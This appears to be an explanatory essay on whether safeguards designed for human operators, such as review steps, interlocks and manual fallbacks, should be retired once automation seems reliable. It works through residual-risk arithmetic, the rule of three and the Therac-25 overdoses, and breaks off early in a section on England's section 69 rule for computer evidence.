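# Removing safeguards built for human operators once automation is judged reliable

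## Safeguards built for human operators and what "reliable enough" means

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to a machine or program. Those people usually worked under precautions, such as a colleague countersigning their work or a guard keeping their hands out of a press. Many of these precautions remain after the task is automated. A *human-era safeguard* is a check, fallback or barrier that dates from when people did the task, or that exists to catch the errors people make. It takes time and money every day, and once the automation has run well for some years, someone proposes removing the safeguard.

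Organisations in medicine, law, navigation, rail, aviation and software have all faced proposals to remove safeguards built for human operators, and some that agreed had to rebuild those safeguards later. The usual argument is that the automation is now reliable enough. Testing that claim requires knowing how often the automation makes a dangerous error and, though this is easily forgotten, how many of those errors the safeguard would have stopped.

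### Kinds of safeguard and ways of retiring them

A *review step* is a point at which a person must approve or inspect work before it takes effect. A shop has one if a supervisor must enter a code before the till pays out a large refund. A *manual fallback* is the equipment, staff and skill needed to do the task without the automation. The stairs beside a lift are one example, though unlike most fallbacks they require no training. A physical barrier blocks the harmful action itself. In machinery it is often an *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a machine from operating in an unsafe state, like the switch that cuts the power when someone opens a microwave oven's door. An interlock works the same way whether a person or a computer gives the command, so handing control to a computer is a weaker reason for removing it than it may seem.

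An organisation can retire any of these safeguards in four ways. It can remove the safeguard. It can apply it less often, so that only one refund in twenty needs the supervisor's approval. It can replace it with another automated check, as the makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did when they replaced hardware interlocks with software. Or it can keep the safeguard in reserve, as a clinic does when it stores paper forms in case its computers fail.

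Reserve is probably the most deceptive of these options. Paper forms last for years, but people lose the skill of working from them sooner. This is *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after automation has taken it over, and it can make a fallback useless while it still appears on every inventory. Thinning is easier to reconsider, because the cases that people still check show whether errors are rising. Managers can also set a *reversion trigger*, a threshold fixed in advance at which they must restore the full safeguard.

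### The case for retirement

The simplest argument for removing human review is the time it takes. Reviewing a million operations for one minute each takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine or ten years of full-time work, whether or not there is anything to find. Review also delays every operation, and in some settings the delay itself does harm.

People often do the task poorly too, and their errors continue while a machine is held back until it is nearly perfect. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), though otherwise full of warnings, gives robotic surgery as an example. Human surgery fails often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly because it could operate where a surgeon could not.

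Safeguards can also cause errors. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic paper on people who supervise machines, cites a study in which computer assistance made a system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. This result could also be read as a case for removing the computer. A reviewer may also overrule a machine that was right. Research summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* indicates that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of making the best use of it.

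Some checks have become a formality. Operators traditionally have to fill in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also thought some review was impossible from the start. If a computer makes a decision faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it followed its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Such a check takes as much work as a real one, and it also does some damage because everyone else in the organisation relies on it.

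These arguments make a strong case that retiring a safeguard is not always reckless. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, three automation researchers quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, accepted low cost as a valid reason to automate, provided that human performance in the whole system does not suffer, a condition that accounts for most of the difficulty.

### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

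Engineers of dangerous plants use a principle called *defence in depth*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Defense in depth*, describes it as the use of several independent and redundant layers, so that nobody relies exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust". On this principle, an excellent record for the automation is not by itself a reason to remove the layer behind it.

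The best-known picture of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others consist of people or procedures. Each has holes, which open, close and move. Harm follows only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Reason traced the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers and managers create through their decisions and that can lie dormant for years.

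Removing a safeguard fits Reason's description of a latent condition fairly well. Managers make the decision, and nothing goes wrong until another layer of defence fails. Reason added that such decisions need not be mistaken. He also counted unworkable procedures and untrustworthy alarms as latent conditions, so a bad safeguard can itself be a weakness. His model is not quantitative, so it doesn't help managers decide how many layers are enough or whether a particular layer is worth having.

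Layers of safeguards help only to the extent that they fail independently. The NRC (2016) distinguishes redundancy, such as having several pumps where one would do, from independence. *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives an everyday example. Someone with an important appointment sets several clock radios, some to a buzzer and some to different stations, but one power cut silences them all because they are all plugged into the wall.

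That is a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that disables the automation and its safeguard together, or several copies of a system at once. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives an equivalent definition and notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, they have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy for reliability. When the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, took up the subject, nuclear engineers were still debating the question of proving their absence in computer-based safety systems.

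Safeguards from the era of human operators were often largely independent of the machine, though nobody had planned this. A human reviewer does not share the machine's power supply or program. When an organisation replaces the reviewer with a second program from the same supplier, fed by the same data, it may keep the same number of layers but lose most of the independence between them.

### Bainbridge and the skill to take over

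A person who backs up a machine is an unusual safeguard, because the machine changes the person. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but still leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are typically watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

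Operators need practice to take over from automation well. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who has not just been controlling the process also has no feel for its present state. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire that feel, but an emergency does not allow that time. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

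Monitoring is also hard for human operators. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Two of her remarks matter especially for decisions to retire safeguards. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she suspected that the plants relied on skills the next generation would not have. If so, the record from the early years of automation is too favorable, because the human fallback was then at its best. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. Cutting the training budget as interventions become rarer is a mistake.

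Later experiments support the main point. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, while people's awareness of the situation and their performance when they returned to manual control got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder.

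Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She ruled out a human fallback for processes that can go wrong within seconds. She argued that the response must then be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

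People also do useful things that aren't in their job descriptions. Reason counted their adjustments to changing events among a system's most important safeguards. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without the human variability they are meant to control. A count of the errors a reviewer officially caught may therefore understate what is lost when the reviewer is removed.

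### A worked example of residual risk

*Residual risk* is the rate of dangerous errors that get past every remaining safeguard. With a single check it equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses. If *e* is the error rate and *c* the *catch rate*, the share of dangerous errors that the safeguard stops, then

residual risk = *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose people make 1 dangerous error in 10,000 operations and a reviewer catches 80% of them. Then 2 errors in 100,000 operations get through (1/10,000 × 0.2). A machine that makes 1 dangerous error in 100,000 operations lets through half as many, even with no reviewer. A manager who switches to the machine and removes the review step can truthfully say that the service is safer than before.

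The machine alone can be compared with the old system, but also with the machine plus the review step. If the manager had kept the review step and it had still caught 80%, the residual risk would have been 2 in a million, a fifth of the machine's risk without review.

| Arrangement | Dangerous errors per million operations | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with review | 100 | 80% | 20 |
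| Machine, no review | 10 | none | 10 |
| Machine, review as good as before | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Machine, review half as good | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Machine, review that misses four times as many | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The reviewer also has to check more operations to catch each dangerous error. Under the old system, the reviewer stopped one for every 12,500 operations reviewed. With the machine, stopping one takes 125,000 reviews, even if the reviewer catches the same share of errors as before. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. It would be absurd to do that many reviews to prevent one mistaken refund, but it could be well worth doing them to prevent a fatal radiation dose.

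The table includes the last two rows because a reviewer's catch rate measured on human work may not carry over to the machine's. One reason is attention. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In the example, the same increase would raise the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 80%, which produces the bottom row. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the experiment stopped at 1 target in 100 and the reviewer faces 1 in 100,000.

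Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Professionals are also prone to missing rare targets, and the problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one, bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. These experiments mostly involved looking at pictures, so the results transfer imperfectly to someone reading a contract or a piece of code, though the direction of the effect is probably the same.

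The other reason is that the errors left may be the ones the reviewer misses. Suppose the old system made 100 dangerous errors per million, of which 80 were obvious slips that the reviewer always caught and 20 were subtle mistakes that the reviewer always missed, for a catch rate of 80%. Suppose the machine makes no slips and half as many subtle mistakes. It now makes 10 errors per million and the reviewer misses all of them, so the catch rate has dropped to zero even though the reviewer is as capable as before.

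Real cases will be less extreme, but software engineers have seen the same pattern when separate teams wrote several versions of a program. They had hoped that the versions would fail on different inputs and could correct one another. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this happens even when the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. An input on which one version fails is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

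A human reviewer differs more from a machine than a second program would, which should help the reviewer catch the machine's errors. Some errors may even be so strange that anyone would spot them, which raises the catch rate. But the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before forming a view. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 review, notes that in radiology and pathology, wrong prompts from an AI system have led clinicians to reverse correct diagnoses.

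So an organisation has to measure the catch rate again after automation, using the errors the machine makes. Researchers have done this for people who approve the actions of software. The simplest method is to plant known errors in the stream of work and count how many the reviewers stop. Without this measurement, an organisation does not know which row of the table applies to it.

### The rule of three

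The machine's own error rate is just as uncertain. The rate of 1 in 100,000 in the example was an assumption. In practice, someone has to infer the rate from a record, and people like to cite a record with no failures.

Suppose each operation fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* operations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

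(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to their fellow surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3 in 100.

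Showing that the machine's error rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 operations without a failure. Showing that the machine without review is better than the old system with review, which has an error rate of 2 in 100,000, takes about 150,000. Showing that the machine alone is as good as the machine with review that is as effective as before, which would have an error rate of 2 in a million, would take about 1.5 million.

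These figures are minimums. A machine whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 operations without a failure, so it would need a much lower error rate to pass the test reliably. At a true rate of 1 in a million, it would pass about 74% of the time. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to roughly 474,000 operations.

The record is also only useful if someone notices the failures. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, it takes 375,000 operations with no recorded failures to support the same claim. Once the review step is removed, there may be nobody counting failures, and a record without any is then very weak evidence of reliability.

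The derivation also assumed that conditions stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that tests predict reliability only for the kind of use they represent, and that the same program can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make things. Strictly, then, the count restarts from zero after any software update.

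Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several such limits together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts from prior knowledge and updates it with the record, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is sound advice when there is solid prior knowledge, for instance from long use of a nearly identical machine. But anyone who claims a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 after 10,000 clean trials is relying mostly on that prior knowledge and has to defend it.

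### Failures too rare to test for

An office system that handles a million transactions a day can collect 300,000 trials by midday. For machines that can kill many people at once, the target is much stricter, too strict to confirm by testing. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini repeat an earlier author's calculation that shows why the requirement is so strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

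Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take, on average, over 1.1 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing, or start with a strong prior belief in its reliability and justify that belief.

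Finding and fixing faults during the test brings diminishing returns, because the common faults turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose from about 290 to about 1,050 units of running time, slightly less than a fourfold improvement, while the total testing needed to get there rose almost twelvefold. They also cited data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running, so a program can contain a great many such faults and still have no recorded failures.

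Multiplying failure probabilities is justified only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each output, with each version failing once in a million executions. They showed that if the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. No feasible test can distinguish these cases, because joint failures may be too rare to observe in a century and still frequent enough to invalidate the reliability claim. Multiplying an error rate by a reviewer's miss rate, as in the worked example, relies on a similar assumption of independence.

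Regulators have mostly dealt with this by certifying good engineering practice without proof that the system meets the reliability figure. *Design for validation* quotes a British Civil Aviation Authority official who conceded that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, which it had certified anyway.

Two decades on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands, against once in ten million for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier. They also rejected a popular reading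 of their work, that nobody can ever justify a claim beyond some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and a protection system with a few lines of code is very different from an air traffic control network.

Besides reducing risk, safeguards can reduce the testing needed to show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, showing a residual risk of 1 in 100,000 for a machine alone takes 300,000 failure-free trials. The risk is the same if the machine fails less than once in 1,000 operations and a separate safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those failures, but showing those two rates takes only about 3,000 and 300 failure-free trials. Again, this works only if the safeguard and the machine fail independently.

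Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a way to weaken that assumption, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets out. They pair a complex system with a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults, and consider the probability that this channel is perfect. The chance that both fail together is then at most the chance that the complex system fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If the first chance is 1 in 10,000 and the second is 1 in 100, both fail together at most 1 time in a million. A switch on a door is quite possibly simple enough to serve as the second channel, but another large program hardly ever is.

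## Therac-25: safety interlocks replaced by software

Makers of radiotherapy machines traditionally used simple electromechanical interlocks to protect patients from dangerous beams. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left many of these out of the Therac-25, which went on sale in late 1982, and relied on software checks instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Nobody officially investigated the accidents. Most of what outsiders know comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

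### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to treat tumours. For tumours near the surface, magnets spread the narrow electron beam to a safe concentration before it entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evened out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment.

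A rotating turntable carried the parts for both treatments and moved the right set into the beam's path. In a third position it held only a mirror, which the operator used to shine a light along the beam's path and line up the patient. The beam was never supposed to be on in that position. If the beam came on at the current used for X-rays while the turntable was in either of the wrong positions, no target or flattener was in place to convert and weaken it. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. Some Therac-25 patients probably received more than 15,000 rads, though over a small area.

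The Therac-20, an earlier model that AECL had built with the French company CGR, could also produce both beams. The two companies had adapted it from an older machine that worked without a computer, adding one for convenience. It kept the older machine's mechanical interlocks, along with separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. If the computer commanded an unsafe combination, these circuits kept the beam off.

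### What AECL left out

AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection of earlier machines. The computer both moved the turntable and checked its position by reading three small switches. Leveson and Turner saw this design as part of a trend in which companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

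The software's history probably also added to confidence in it. One programmer developed it over several years from the program for the Therac-6, a machine that produced only X-rays, and AECL borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron treatment. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, required only a notification, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In effect, the records of older machines counted in favour of the Therac-25, although it lacked their interlocks.

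AECL weakened a second safeguard before the first machine reached a hospital. Operators set up each treatment by hand beside the patient and then typed the same values at a console outside the room, and the computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so AECL let them copy the values across by pressing the return key. The screen still displayed "verified" beside each value, but the computer was comparing each copied value with itself.

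### The 1983 safety analysis

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her textbook *Safeware*, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

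On this basis, AECL estimated a 1 in 100 billion probability that the computer would select the wrong energy and a 4 in a billion probability that it would select the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either number. If the first number was a probability per treatment, then by the rule of three, supporting it would require 300 billion treatments without a failure.

The bigger problem was that both numbers apparently covered only hardware failures, even though software was by then responsible for nearly all of the machine's safety. A programming mistake recurs whenever the same conditions arise, even on perfect hardware, and the analysis included no probability for this.

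### Six overdoses

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Skin grafts and minor disability |
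| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 when AECL re-created the fault | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already terminally ill |

The instruments that measured the dose gave a low reading because the beam was too concentrated for them. At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and did this four times in all as the machine kept stopping. This was normal practice, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

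That left the patients' own reactions as the only real sign of an overdose, and people discounted them. When the Marietta patient said the technician had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that the machine could not have caused an overdose. It also told them it knew of no similar cases, although it had sent an engineer to Hamilton to investigate one. Moseley, who worked at AECL as a student, recalls in *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (2026) that in late 1987 the accidents were "not a topic of polite conversation" at the physicists' daily coffee.

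### The editing fault

The operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to reach the bottom of the screen and switched on the beam. She had done this job for some time and was fast. Inside the computer, several tasks were running at once and exchanging information through shared variables:

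1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, one task marked data entry as complete. Another had loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and begun adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The program was meant to look for edits during those eight seconds. Because of a coding mistake, it switched off this check after the first magnet and missed any edit made later.
3. Her correction went into a shared variable. A separate task read it and moved the turntable to the electron position.
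4. When the magnets were ready, the program looked at the marker for completed data entry. The marker recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, so the program moved on without reloading the beam settings.

The beam now had X-ray settings and the turntable was in the electron position. The software apparently contained no check that the two agreed. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient, who was trying to get up, received a second dose. She could not see or hear him because her video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

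Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then went through her keystrokes with her and found that the fault depended on editing quickly. He needed practice to reproduce it reliably, and AECL's engineer could not do so until Hager told him to type faster. A fault of this kind becomes more likely as operators gain experience, so the machine's early record would have understated the risk.

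*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses a simplified formal model to examine the same weakness. As long as the operator chooses a mode, confirms it and fires, the modelled machine never fires an X-ray beam without the flattener in place, even if the operator presses the enter key extra times. If the operator changes the mode, however, the machine can fire the beam without the flattener, so a test that followed only the expected steps would have passed.

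### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, and had to give a "set" command to bring it back. While the machine waited for this command and other steps, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter, and whenever the counter was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position.

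The counter was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. On every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command on one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. Nobody can establish which faults caused the three overdoses of 1985, though an FDA official thought this one probably caused the overdose at Hamilton.

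### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the editing fault too. The centre trained students on the machine, and ever since acquiring it had seen fuses blow and breakers trip whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then disappeared for months. Borger worked out that new students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways. He found that certain editing sequences went with the blown fuses, and traced the problem to the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

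Residual risk is *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the software's own error rate and *c* is the catch rate. The Therac-20 had a clean record because *c* was close to 1 for this fault, so the record was no evidence that *e* was low. The Therac-6 could not have exposed the fault either, because it had only one mode. The borrowed routines for electron treatment therefore had a good record only on a machine with interlocks, and AECL reused them on one without. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

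AECL may not have reasoned from the Therac-20's record. Its quality assurance manager apparently learned only after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. This hardly excuses AECL, since a company that does not know where its code came from cannot check how the old hardware kept that code safe.

The blown fuses were also useful data that nobody collected. Each one meant the barrier had worked, so counting them would have given a rough minimum for how often the software went wrong. But replacing a fuse is easy, and a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem. Before removing a barrier, an organisation should log how often it operates and find out why.

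### Putting the hardware back

After the Hamilton incident, AECL suspected a fault in one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position, but it could not reproduce the failure. For its first repair, it changed the design so that one faulty switch could not make the computer misread the turntable's position. It told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report on the incident, AECL admitted that it could not be firm about the cause. The physicist at Yakima later cited the claimed improvement as a reason the staff had not believed that their first patient's burn was an overdose.

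In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic's parent foundation recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor that would verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for the sensor in January. AECL did not install one, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to force a full reset of the machine, but AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could continue treatment after a malfunction from five to three.

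After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to users advising them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch underneath in the open position. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan. The first version of AECL's plan, in June 1986, included a circuit to cut off the beam independently of the software. Over the following months, the FDA kept asking for a software test plan, and AECL replied that no single one existed. Some clinics had already acted on their own, including one in Vancouver that had added an interlock AECL called redundant.

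None of AECL's planned changes was in place when the second Yakima patient was burned in January 1987, although a company manager said they would have prevented the burn. In a February notice quoted by Leveson and Turner, the FDA told AECL that a hardware interlock on the turntable appeared necessary and asked the company to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine. Canada took the same step. The FDA explained in an internal memo that it could not find every way the software might fail, so correcting the known bugs was not enough. The advice to stop routine use lasted until August.

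AECL issued its fifth and final revision of the plan on 21 July 1987. Its most important hardware changes were:

- a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, where the old software had needed three high readings and 300 milliseconds
- a potentiometer on the turntable, with a display that let operators see its exact position
- an interlock to ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays.

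The plan also required a full reset after any interruption involving the dose measurement. A further safety analysis in 1988 treated any combination of software faults as a single event and assumed that the software would do nothing to limit an accident it had started. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection. He found no errors in its logic, but the code was too complex for him to be confident in it in the time available, so AECL added interlocks for both functions, to be installed by mid-1989.

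With independent hardware in place, the FDA no longer needed to believe that the software was free of faults. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found them all, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, however, lists two software defects as the recall's cause and does not mention the missing interlocks.

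### Leveson's assessment thirty years later

*Accident prevention in radiotherapy* concludes from the case, among other lessons, that nobody should rely on software alone for safety. But in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson (2017) found that engineers still often replaced hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them, which removes much of their independence. She gave no figures, so this is an expert's judgement from three decades of studying accidents. She also thought the FDA's follow-through had been weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

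She most harshly criticised calculated probabilities like those in AECL's fault tree. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used such a calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. An accident investigator rarely sees the calculations that turned out to be right, so her experience does not show how often they fail. As an alternative, she pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. The navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963 and had lost none covered by it since, though other parts of the programme may explain much of the improvement.

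Leveson considers the Therac-25 unusual in that its programmers made coding errors. In nearly all other software-related accidents, she argues, the program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. Testing a program against its specification cannot reveal errors in the specification itself. A hardware interlock can still stop the resulting accident, because it responds to the turntable's position and the beam's strength, whatever caused them.

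## England's rule that computer evidence must be proved reliable

From 1986 to 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales refused computer records unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, because a court cannot question a program as it can a bookkeeper. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal the rule, and courts now assume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In the fifteen years after the repeal, the Post Office used figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon to prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches. The old rule was so easy to satisfy that it might not have prevented many of these convictions, though campaigners often blame them on its repeal.

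### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer record was admissible only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant times, or that any malfunction had not affected the record.

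The rule was easier to satisfy than it sounds. Under the Act, someone responsible for operating the computer could sign a certificate, and only had to state the position to the best of their knowledge and belief. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that the tills' central computer had given no trouble, and said that the prosecution would rarely need an expert. In 1997 it allowed a reading from a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock had no effect on how the machine processed the reading. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, remarked that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly. The legal scholar Stephen Mason called this remark "not merely dangerous but also vacuous" (quoted in Christie, 2023, *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police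 and Criminal Evidence*).

After the repeal took effect in April 2000, courts applied a presumption from common law, which is made by judges' decisions. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been malfunctioning, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

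The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the defendant now had to be the first to challenge the computer's figures. Without evidence about how the computer had been working, section 69 excluded the record, whereas the presumption allows it.

### The Law Commission's case for repeal

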